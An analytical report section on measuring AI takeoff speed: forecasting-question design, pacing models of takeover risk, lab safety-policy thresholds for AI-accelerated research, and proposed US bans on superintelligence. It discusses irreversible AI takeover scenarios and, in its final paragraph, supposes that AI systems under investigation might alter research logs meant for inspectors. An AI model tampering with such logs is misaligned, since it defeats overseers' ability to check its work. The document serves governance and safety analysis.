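The institute corrected its text. It had chosen the question's wording so that it could score the answers, because in 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true but can still count votes. The defense is reasonable, but at least one experienced forecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and titotal suspects that many others did. The suggested remedy was to ask for the probability directly and add separate questions about the vote. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability directly.

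Another critic objected that even the slow scenario has robots unloading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, which the critic thought very unlikely. Panelists who agreed still had to choose "slow" as the closest match, so their answers look the same as those of panelists who expected the slow scenario.

### What "three times as fast" means

*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR's pilot study with the same institute, asked 8 experts and 10 highly accurate forecasters for the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The study defined this as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

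The factor is easy to misjudge. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year in the base period, it would grow about 3 million-fold over six years. Matching that in two years would take growth of about 1,700-fold a year. A participant who tripled the yearly factor would picture 36-fold growth a year, or only about 1,300-fold over two years.

METR also described the acceleration informally, as three years of recent improvements (from before ChatGPT to GPT-5) happening every year, which uses a different base period from the formal wording. The study was about AI speeding up research, but the formal wording doesn't mention a cause, so an acceleration caused by a huge increase in spending on chips would also count.

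METR saw signs that participants understood the terms differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the other forecasters were split. The two groups' estimates of the chance of disasters following such an acceleration were therefore partly about different scenarios.

### What starts and stops the clock

Forecasting platforms eventually have to settle their questions, so they have to write more rules. On Metaculus, where users forecast for points, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is about the time from the first weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. An older question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Metaculus, 2020), instead uses a superintelligent "oracle" as the endpoint, usually meaning an AI that only answers questions. On Manifold, where most trading uses play money, users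 can bet on whether AGI and superintelligence will arrive within six months of each other. In a private wager, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet against the economist Benjamin Moll and one ally. The table adds Christiano's output criterion, which Metaculus turned into a question in 2018.

| Question | Clock starts | Clock stops | Who decides | If the end never comes |
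|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months to superintelligent AI | First weak AGI | First superintelligent AI | The platform | More than 600 months |
| Months to an oracle | First weak AGI | First superintelligent oracle | The platform | More than 360 months |
| Four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | No start; only the order counts | First one-year doubling | The platform | The title doesn't cover this |
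| AGI and superintelligence within six months | Most users in a monthly poll think AGI exists | Most think superintelligence exists | The voters | "No" once seven months have passed |
| Explosive US growth by the end of 2033 | No start | Output per person 15% above its earlier peak | Official statistics, or an arbiter if disputed | The doubters win in early 2034 |

Forecasts of takeoff speed vary with the endpoint chosen. At one point in late 2025, forecasters expected superintelligent AI 32.6 months after weak AGI and an oracle 22.4 months after it.

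The starting points are harder to reconcile. At one point in 2026, Metaculus forecasters had a median date of September 2027 for the first weakly general AI and November 2030 for the first general AI. They also expected superintelligence 28.1 months after weakly general AI. A reader who added that to September 2027 without checking the definitions would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI. However, medians don't strictly add, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence.

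An AI could also satisfy a question's conditions for general AI without being what most people mean by the term. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave this a 76% chance. The outcome depends on whether the market's creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

A company's announcement may not settle a forecasting question. OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had developed an "automated research intern", but FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, still gave its own version of the milestone a 43% probability because it had required an "autonomous" system. Published measurements are harder to dispute, but questions based on them can still be unclear. In Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time*, a trader had to ask whether the market used the 50% or the 80% horizon, and what calculation would decide it.

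Manifold's six-month market avoids such arguments by leaving "AGI" and "superintelligence" undefined and counting votes on whether each exists, so it measures when opinion changes. If most voters take two years to accept that AGI exists but recognize superintelligence immediately, a 26-month takeoff will appear to take two months. If voters recognize superintelligence before AGI, which is contradictory, the market's creator chose to count the result as a fast takeoff.

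### When a condition never occurs

Metaculus forecasters give a slow takeoff a 57% chance on the doubling question, which is scheduled to resolve in January 2050. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether any four-year doubling would occur before 2050, and forecasters gave that a 43% chance. If the first question ends in 2050, its probability can't be higher than the second's, because a slow takeoff includes a four-year doubling.

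The forecasters may differ, or they may expect the first question to stay open after 2050. Many may also be assuming that some takeoff happens and forecasting only its type. In that case, the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 is at most 57% of 43%, or about 25%. A sentence about stagnation in the title would have made clear which figure the forecasters meant.

Questions about growth after AGI can also miss growth that comes before it. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) covers growth of at least 30% in any of the fifteen years after human-level AI. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) allows negative answers, so it also covers growth before AGI. Forecasters give a one-in-four chance that output will first rise 25% above every previous year's level at least 1.9 years before AGI.

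Comparing output with every previous year, not just the last, also excludes recoveries from earlier falls. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* has a similar rule. If US output per person fell from 100 to 80 and then rose to 98 within a year, it would have grown by 22.5%, but the bet would not pay out because output would still be below its peak.

The bettors also named the official data series and agreed to wait for a later estimate if growth came out between 14.5% and 15.5%. They specified that only humans count in the population, even if statisticians someday include AI systems. But their criterion doesn't mention AI. If the population fell by 14% and output stayed the same, output per person would rise by 16%, and the believers in explosive AI growth would win.

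### One question, three misleading answers

The evident purpose of the question about superintelligent AI is to find out how long people will have between the first general systems and vastly superhuman ones. Two details can defeat it. The companion question on Metaculus dates weak AGI from when someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced" it. And one definition of superintelligent AI on the platform requires it to match the best people at any task people could do in 2021, including professional sports, though it may design robots to do them. With those marks, the question could resolve misleadingly in at least three futures:

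- A company builds a weak AGI in January 2028 but keeps it secret until January 2030. Superintelligence follows in March 2030. The answer is 2 months, although the transition took 26.
- Four months after weak AGI, AI is far better than any expert at every kind of intellectual work. Robots need another six years to match professional footballers. The answer is 76 months, although people had four months to prepare.
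- AI becomes superintelligent within a week and kills everyone. Nobody is left to enter the answer, so the forecasters who predicted the fastest takeoff get no credit.

### Why the rewards come too late

The third future is an extreme case of a general problem. Forecasters do their best work when they expect to be scored and can learn from the result, but these questions are scheduled to resolve decades or centuries from now. casens's question is scheduled to resolve in 2200, and the one about an oracle in 2300. The doubling question and its companion, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), both stop accepting new forecasts around the start of 2030, twenty years before they are scheduled to resolve.

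Using real money doesn't solve the problem if traders have to pay in advance. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in January 2050 is worth about 33 cents in late 2026. A trader who was 90% sure of winning that dollar would pay no more than about 29 cents, so reading that price as a probability would greatly understate the trader's confidence.

Takeoff also changes how much the winnings are worth. In the growth bet, the believers stake $1 against each $4 from the doubters, which the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* presents as an implied probability of 20%. Both sides break even at that probability if a dollar is equally useful whoever wins. But if explosive growth makes everyone much richer, a dollar might be only half as useful. The believers' $4 would then be worth $2 to them, and they would need a probability of one in three to break even. The doubters' possible loss would shrink in the same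 way, so they could accept these odds while privately giving explosive growth a 30% chance.

Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. Metaculus forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. They may be right, but a forecaster who thought the chance was 40% could lose points for saying so if humans survived and would gain nothing if they didn't. A partial remedy is a bet in which someone who doubts extinction pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if humans are still alive.

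Near-term questions have none of these problems. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours. METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

### A question that could be settled

A better question about takeoff speed would state all five parts of a definition, use marks that someone can test, and pay out while the result still matters to the forecasters. For example:

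*In how many months will the best AI system on sale go from qualifying in 20 of 100 listed non-physical occupations to qualifying in 80?*

The system qualifies in an occupation under the Forecasting Research Institute's criterion if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

| Part of the definition | In this question |
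|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of occupations in which AI qualifies, from a list drawn at random and published beforehand |
| Starting mark | First test in which a system qualifies in at least 20 |
| Ending mark | First test in which a system qualifies in at least 80 |
| Clock | Calendar months, with a test every three months |
| Unit | The best single system on sale at the time of each test |

The organizers would also need rules for the awkward cases:

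- A named testing group decides, and a named substitute takes over if it closes. Its first published result stands.
- If the first test already finds 20 occupations, or no system reaches 20 by the end of 2032, the organizers cancel the question and return all stakes.
- If a system reaches 20 but none reaches 80 within the next 60 months, the answer is "more than 60 months".
- If the same test is the first to find both 20 and 80, the answer is "less than three months".
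- The clock keeps running during wars, shortages and deliberate pauses.
- Separate questions cover the steps from 20 to 40, 40 to 60 and 60 to 80, and each pays as soon as it settles.

If a system first qualified in 20 occupations in the March 2028 test and in 80 in the December 2029 test, the answer would be 21 months. Because the tests are three months apart, the true interval could be from 18 to 24 months. Testing 100 occupations every quarter would be expensive, and systems that companies keep private would not count. The end point is also well short of superintelligence, but people would probably still be able to run the last test and pay the winners at that point.

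## Which measures matter for safety and governance

A legislature needs to know how many months it will have to act, and an employment ministry needs to know when jobs will start to disappear. No single measure of takeoff speed answers both questions. The table pairs some practical questions with the measures that come closest to answering them.

| Question | Useful measure | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
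| How long do people have to respond? | Calendar time from a recognizable milestone to the point of no return | Doublings of world output |
| Will weaker systems give warning? | Kokotajlo's five conditions, taken separately | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence |
| How much safety work fits in? | Time at each capability level, and how much each month of research achieves | Total length of takeoff |
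| How large an advantage does a lead bring? | Lead in months, combined with the pace of physical technology | Lead in benchmark points |
| How long could the leader stop? | Time the runner-up would need to catch up | The lead itself |
| Can outsiders see what is happening? | Gap between the best internal and public systems | Revenue |
| When will workers need help? | Employment, wages and AI's share of the economy | AI's abilities |

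### Time to respond

Mowshowitz counts the time left until six different events, which range from AI gaining a particular ability to everyone's death. The length of a takeoff is the time between two events, so these six alone allow fifteen different lengths. The lengths that matter most for governments end at the point of no return. Mowshowitz expects people to lose control gradually but still finds it useful to speak of such a point.

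People may not recognize the point of no return when it comes, so forecasters have to use a capability milestone instead. Suppose they choose TED-AI, and it arrives 18 months after the Automated Coder. If a government needs four months to accept that the Automated Coder has arrived and another year to pass and enforce a law, it has two months to spare. If the takeoff takes nine months, the same law comes seven months too late. Both calculations overstate the time available if people lose control before TED-AI arrives.

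### Kokotajlo's five conditions

The number of months says little about what people will have learned by the end of them. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo therefore defines a slower takeoff as one that better meets five conditions:

- **Warning shots:** smaller failures that people can learn from come before any catastrophic one.
- **Heterogeneity:** the AI systems that matter are diverse, and not, for example, all adapted from the same trained model.
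- **Risk awareness:** many more people are much more worried about AI.
- **Multipolarity:** progress is spread across many projects.
- **Craziness:** new technology has already made the world strange, and many important things are happening quickly.

Kokotajlo applies most of these to a "crucial period" leading up to the first major potential point of no return. None of them includes a duration. A two-year takeoff with public failures and many competing projects could leave people better prepared than a secret five-year takeoff. The definition is therefore more relevant to safety than any count of months or doublings.

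The drawback is the lack of a precise test, as Kokotajlo concedes. People may not even know when the crucial period ends. Evidence from 2026 is hard to interpret. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* mentions a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face as a safety incident, and an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked for help to develop ways of slowing AI down. The hack might count as a warning shot and the letter as a sign of risk awareness. But observers could disagree about whether anyone learned enough from the hack, or whether a handful of leading companies counts as many projects.

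The five conditions are more useful as separate questions than as one definition, because a combined score would hide which of them hold. Forecasters could measure multipolarity by the leading project's share of computing power, for example, and heterogeneity by the share of AI use that relies on the most popular underlying model. Kokotajlo himself says one advantage of the definition is that it prompts people to ask whether some conditions will hold without the others.

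### How the length of takeoff enters the pacing models

Proposals to "pace" AI would slow its development at dangerous levels of ability to allow more time for safety work. To illustrate its proposals, the AI Futures Project supposed that a full-speed takeoff from Automated Coder to TED-AI would last 1.5 years and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The economist Gan built a model around these two numbers in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

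Gan's capability scale runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. Danger comes both from having a system in use and from moving to a more capable one. Safety research reduces both kinds:

share of danger remaining = e^(−S)

Here S is the stock of safety knowledge. It grows by 0.086 a month if a company devotes 5% of its computing power to safety, so each month of research reduces the danger from every later system by about 8%.

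The table shows what happens if takeoff is half or twice as long. Only the overall speed of AI research changes, and Gan's other settings stay the same, including how dangerous each system would be without safety research.

| | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months from Automated Coder to halfway | 7.2 | 15.1 | 31.9 |
| Months from halfway to TED-AI | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
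| Safety knowledge at halfway | 0.62 | 1.30 | 2.75 |
| Safety knowledge at TED-AI | 0.78 | 1.55 | 3.10 |
| Share of danger remaining at TED-AI | 46% | 21% | 4.5% |
| Chance of catastrophe during takeoff | about 89% | 75% | about 35% |

Doubling the length of takeoff doubles the knowledge available at TED-AI, which squares the share of danger that remains (0.21² is about 0.045). Halving the length halves the knowledge, which takes the square root of that share.

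However, most of the extra time comes early. Lengthening takeoff from 18 months to 36 adds almost 17 months before the halfway point and just over one month after it. In Gan's 18-month case, three-quarters of the danger comes after that point. The AI Futures Project also considers time late in takeoff more valuable, partly because smarter AI systems can then help with safety research.

The table assumes that early research protects fully against later systems. If only research from the second half of the scale helped against TED-AI, doubling the length of takeoff would reduce the remaining danger only from 78% to 70%. If people learned nothing from safety research, a longer takeoff would be more dangerous in this model, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer.

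The quantities an author holds fixed matter as much as the length of takeoff. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, also tries a 36-month takeoff, but refits the model so that a single full-speed project still has a 75% chance of catastrophe. This in effect assumes that the systems are more dangerous to begin with, which cancels the benefit of the extra research. A reader who missed this change when comparing the two calculations could conclude either that doubling the length of takeoff halves the risk or that it makes no difference.

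The 18 months are also only an example. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this transition range from 9 to 18 months, while the forecasters' 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The reduction in danger from a month of safety research is even less certain, since nobody has measured it. Gan derived the 0.086 from the AI Futures Project's guess that careful regulation could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%.

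### What a few months' lead buys

During a takeoff, a six-month lead becomes more valuable as progress speeds up. On Gan's 18-month path, AI covers about 10% of the capability scale in the first six months and about 70% in the last six. To estimate how much a lead would help in a war, a government would also need something like Cotra's measure of how fast physical technology is advancing.

A leader may be able to pause for longer than its current lead before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is about four to eight months ahead of China, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted AI development. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so it would slow as the gap closed and there was less left to copy.

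In a simple version of Gan's model of this process, the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed and copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month:

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months before the follower catches up, compared with six months if there is no copying.

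Catch-up time also matters for an agreement in which both countries pause, because it limits how long each has to detect and answer cheating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that secretly resumed work could catch up. In Gan's full model, it would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. If takeoff takes 36 months and catching up would still take 12 months at the start, the last figure is 5.8 months, so the length of takeoff hardly affects the decision about a pause in this comparison.

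The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* applies similar reasoning to the level at which a pause should begin. If AI speeds up its own development, a rogue group needs less time to get from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous abilities than from 60% to 80% (about three weeks compared with five on Gan's full-speed path). A pause at 80% might therefore be too late even if the existing systems were harmless.

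### Whether anyone outside can see it

Time to respond is useful only if people know that a takeoff is under way. In their 2026 report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues ask how quickly AI will improve after reaching human level on key tasks, and whether the improvement will be "observable in time to respond". People who expect a gradual takeoff think companies will deploy each advance, and its effects will be visible, before the next one arrives. Those who expect a rapid takeoff think years of progress could happen inside laboratories within weeks or months. A third group expects superintelligence to arrive a decade or more after AI that can fully automate research, because of limits on hardware, data or ideas.

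*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants disagreed about how likely extreme acceleration was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and could happen secretly inside companies. Faster research could also widen the gap between the best internal systems and the best public ones. On Gan's 18-month path, if a company released each system three months after building it, the best public system would be only halfway up the capability scale when the company had TED-AI.

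Outsiders need information from inside the companies. Sarma and colleagues favor tracking the share of AI research that AI does, but warn that companies might need more automation just to keep progress at its old pace. A progress multiplier avoids this problem because it measures how much faster progress is, but someone with inside access has to estimate it. METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can give outsiders this access, though with heavy redactions.

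More data may not end the disagreement, because Toner and colleagues found that experts with different assumptions about how AI research works could interpret the same evidence differently. They still recommend collecting evidence more systematically, since outsiders now depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too infrequent if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s, and a nine-month takeoff could begin and end between two assessments.

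### The case for watching diffusion instead

Some experts think policymakers should pay less attention to what AI can do in a laboratory and more to how quickly it spreads through the economy. As Sarma and colleagues summarize this view, regulation, liability, reorganization and the need for physical equipment will slow adoption however capable AI becomes. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that in past technological revolutions, the balance of power shifted toward countries that spread a technology widely, and not necessarily toward those that pioneered it. If AI follows this pattern, governments would have many years to adapt after a jump in laboratory abilities.

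Early evidence fits both this view and the opposing one. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but a study of Danish workers found minimal economic effects through early 2024, long before today's systems were released.

People who expect rapid diffusion reply that earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI could learn a company's procedures on the job and solve the problems that had kept the company from using it. Nobody has yet seen such abilities at work across an economy, so adoption rates so far can't show whether this reply is right.

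A stronger reply is that some dangers don't depend on diffusion. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells it. They would base security policy mainly on demonstrated abilities and let economic policy respond to observed changes in jobs, wages and productivity. But governments need to start some of the economic work before those changes appear, because retraining programs and portable benefits take years to set up.

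Diffusion is therefore the right measure for employment policy, but security policymakers should not wait for it before acting. Under a proposal from the think tank IFP, if automated AI research crossed a threshold for severe risk, incentives would move computing power and staff from the risky work to either spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer. Regulators would need a measure of AI capability to decide when to act, and measures of adoption and safety to find out whether the shift was working.

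## Speed thresholds in company policies and proposed laws

Some AI companies have adopted rules based on measures of takeoff speed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each describe a speed-up in AI research that calls for extra precautions. Each also sets an automation threshold based on how much of the research AI could do without people.

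| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Overall AI capabilities | Time needed for a generational improvement in models | AI progress |
| Base period | The expected pace and the fastest extended pace, both without significant AI help | 2024 | Historical rates |
| Multiplier | 2 | 5 | None; the acceleration must be substantial |
| Required duration | None; expecting the pace is enough | Several months | None |
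| Automation threshold | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | A superhuman research-scientist agent | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |
| Consequence | Security projects, monitoring, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security and deployment safeguards |

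The last column follows the wording Google DeepMind adopted in September 2025. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the main changes since then are earlier tracking of some risks and stronger security against misuse.

### What the multipliers mean

In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double that pace, two ordinary years of progress happen in one, so effective compute grows 81-fold. With the same 9-fold baseline, OpenAI's fivefold pace would mean 59,000-fold growth a year.

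OpenAI's threshold also requires the faster pace to last for several months. If "several" means four, OpenAI's models will have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the company reaches the threshold. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that OpenAI defines neither "several months" nor a generational improvement.

The base year is also a problem because OpenAI's pace roughly doubled during 2024. If it doubled halfway through the year, five times the year's average would be 7.5 times the earlier pace but 3.75 times the later one.

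Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at twice the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, with no fixed base year. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on average, and 14 during their best three generations, they would have to gain 28 points a year to reach the threshold, which is 2.8 times the average.

Progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI, a baseline that rises when hiring and other causes speed up the work. Of the twofold speed-up that METR estimated for October 2026, AI accounted for a factor of about 1.7, and hiring and other causes for a factor of 1.15. If those other causes contributed the same amount, the overall pace would have to be about 2.3 times the old one to meet the threshold.

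Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used different wording. In March 2025, the company split its threshold for AI research in two, according to its record of changes. AI would reach the first threshold by fully automating entry-level research, and the second by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The February 2026 version instead referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which by Greenblatt's rule of thumb would speed up research only about 1.5-fold. In April, Anthropic clarified that "progress" meant progress in AI capabilities.

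The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, gave a threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress as an example of what would meet its threshold. The September 2025 version doesn't include that number, so two people could agree that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.5 and still disagree about whether the company had reached its threshold.

The consequences of crossing the threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic can still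 pause, but crossing the threshold doesn't require it to.

### Automation without speed, and speed without automation

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR objected that this argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Suppose AI does 90% of every research project almost instantly, and people still have to do the rest. Research could then go about ten times as fast, but companies would still need their researchers. A policy with only an automation threshold would treat this situation as safe.

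A company could also cross Anthropic's automation threshold without its research speeding up. The threshold counts AI systems that cost up to five times as much as the staff they could replace, so a company that replaced its staff on the day it crossed the threshold might pay five times as much for research that went no faster. Crossing it would still be informative, because computing costs tend to fall and AI workers are easy to copy.

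Automation can also be hard to judge. When Anthropic decided in February that Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, it admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the risk report's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

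### Just under two

Anthropic published its next risk report in August, covering its models as of July 15. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2.

The private version was less definite and gave a central estimate just below 2. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had derived 1.97 from one leading indicator, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

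A multiplier of 1.97 can correctly be described as "less than two" or "roughly two". The first description states whether the multiplier is below the policy's threshold, while the second conveys how hard it is to tell from the evidence. If the multiplier were rising by 1 a year, it would go from 1.97 to 2 in 11 days, which is less than the 30 days Anthropic's policy allows between the date a risk report covers and its publication.

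Whether a company has crossed the threshold also depends on how it combines its indicators. The policy refers to overall capabilities but doesn't specify a method. If three indicators showed accelerations of 1.5, 1.97 and 2.4, a company that used the average, 1.96, or required all three to reach 2 would not have crossed the threshold, but one that used the highest would have.

In its November review, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. It said they had plausibly crossed the threshold, without claiming that they probably had. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

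### Observed or expected

Anthropic's position changed within days of that review, as Zinner traces through the company's filings for its stock-market listing. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

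A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

Counting expected progress makes sense because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will take precautions late. But Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how far ahead to look or how confident the company has to be. Suppose AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.5, and a company expects that multiplier to rise by 0.5 a year. The company meets the threshold of 2 if it looks a year ahead, but not if it looks six months ahead, when it expects 1.75. With no limit on how far ahead to look, any company that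 expects AI eventually to double the pace of research would have to declare the threshold met today.

Outsiders can't check the forecast either, because Anthropic didn't disclose which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also stopped METR from describing some evidence, including forecasts for future models.

A stricter approach is to act when nobody can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI did this for cyberattack capabilities in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level. By that standard, Anthropic would have met its own threshold in July, since it considered a factor above 2 plausible. The drawback is that weak tests make such a threshold easier to meet, because they let a company rule out less.

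It is unclear how much the November decision obliges Anthropic to do. The policy requires external review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. But Anthropic based its decision on its overall progress and on models it hasn't finished, so the company could have met the threshold without having a model that triggers the review. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy page, last updated on December 2, lists the July text as current.

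### Definitions in proposed laws

A company can decide what an unclear term in its own policy means, but the terms in a law must be clear enough for a regulator and a court to interpret them the same way, even when the company disagrees.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, which it defines in two ways, and a system that meets either definition would be illegal. The first definition covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

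The first definition is much easier to meet than any other definition of superintelligence in this field. It requires only that a system match people, whereas Bostrom's endpoint is far beyond humanity's combined intellect. The summary doesn't specify which people, or how many domains count as a broad range. If the comparison is with a typical adult, existing systems could qualify. Reason magazine objects in the title of a November article that the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI".

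A regulator could make this definition testable by listing tasks, pass marks and a comparison group, but the words about easy modification would still be hard to apply. GPT-6 Astra, for example, would reach a pass mark of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 only with an adapter, so a regulator who tested it without one would wrongly conclude that the model was legal.

The second definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test it directly. A regulator would have to infer the ability to overthrow a government from narrower skills, such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and experts would disagree about which combination was enough. "Undermining" a government is a weaker requirement, since a system that only produced effective propaganda might meet it.

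According to Reason, the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. This is an attempt to act near the start of takeoff instead of at its end. Whether a regulator could enforce this ban depends on how the law defines each trait. A ban on AI that can copy itself onto another company's computers, for instance, would allow a fairly clear test, but a ban on AI that could greatly speed up research would not, because the regulator would have to estimate how fast research would go without the AI.

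Neither definition of superintelligence mentions speed. A system that fell just short of both could make AI research ten times as fast without violating that part of the ban. The bill's temporary pause might cover such a system, but the pause ends when a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place, however fast AI is improving by then.

### Could a regulator measure self-improvement?

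Reason also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. People use that term for everything from AI-written code to research done without people, so legislators would have to choose what to forbid.

| What a law might forbid | What a regulator would have to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI writing code for new AI | Who or what wrote the code | Covers everyday programming tools |
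| AI speeding up research beyond a set multiple | The pace of research without AI | Nobody can observe it |
| AI research without people | Whether people make a real contribution | A company could pay someone to approve every step |
| AI above a tested level of ability | The result of an agreed test | The test may not reflect the ability to do AI research |

A limit on speed is the hardest to enforce. Even after eleven weeks of unusual access to Anthropic, METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from about 1.3 to 3. If the legal limit were 2, the same evidence could support both a regulator's accusation and the company's defense. A regulator with legal powers could at least demand evidence that companies can now withhold.

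The LessWrong critique of OpenAI's policy proposes a limit on ability instead, under which OpenAI would halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This limit requires no base period or estimate of AI's share of the credit, but testing it requires tasks that take people about two months. If three people attempted each of 50 such tasks, the human comparison alone would take 25 person-years of work, though many people could work at once.

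If horizons double every 3.5 months, the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible in METR's figures could also make the halt come about four months too early or too late. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the error could grow as models approach the limit.

Records of how companies do their research might be more useful to a regulator than either kind of test. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior. An inspector with access to such logs could check which experiments people had chosen, how long they had spent reviewing results and how often they had overruled an AI system. That would make a ban on research done without people easier to enforce, though the inspector would need to be sure the AI systems under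 investigation hadn't altered the logs.
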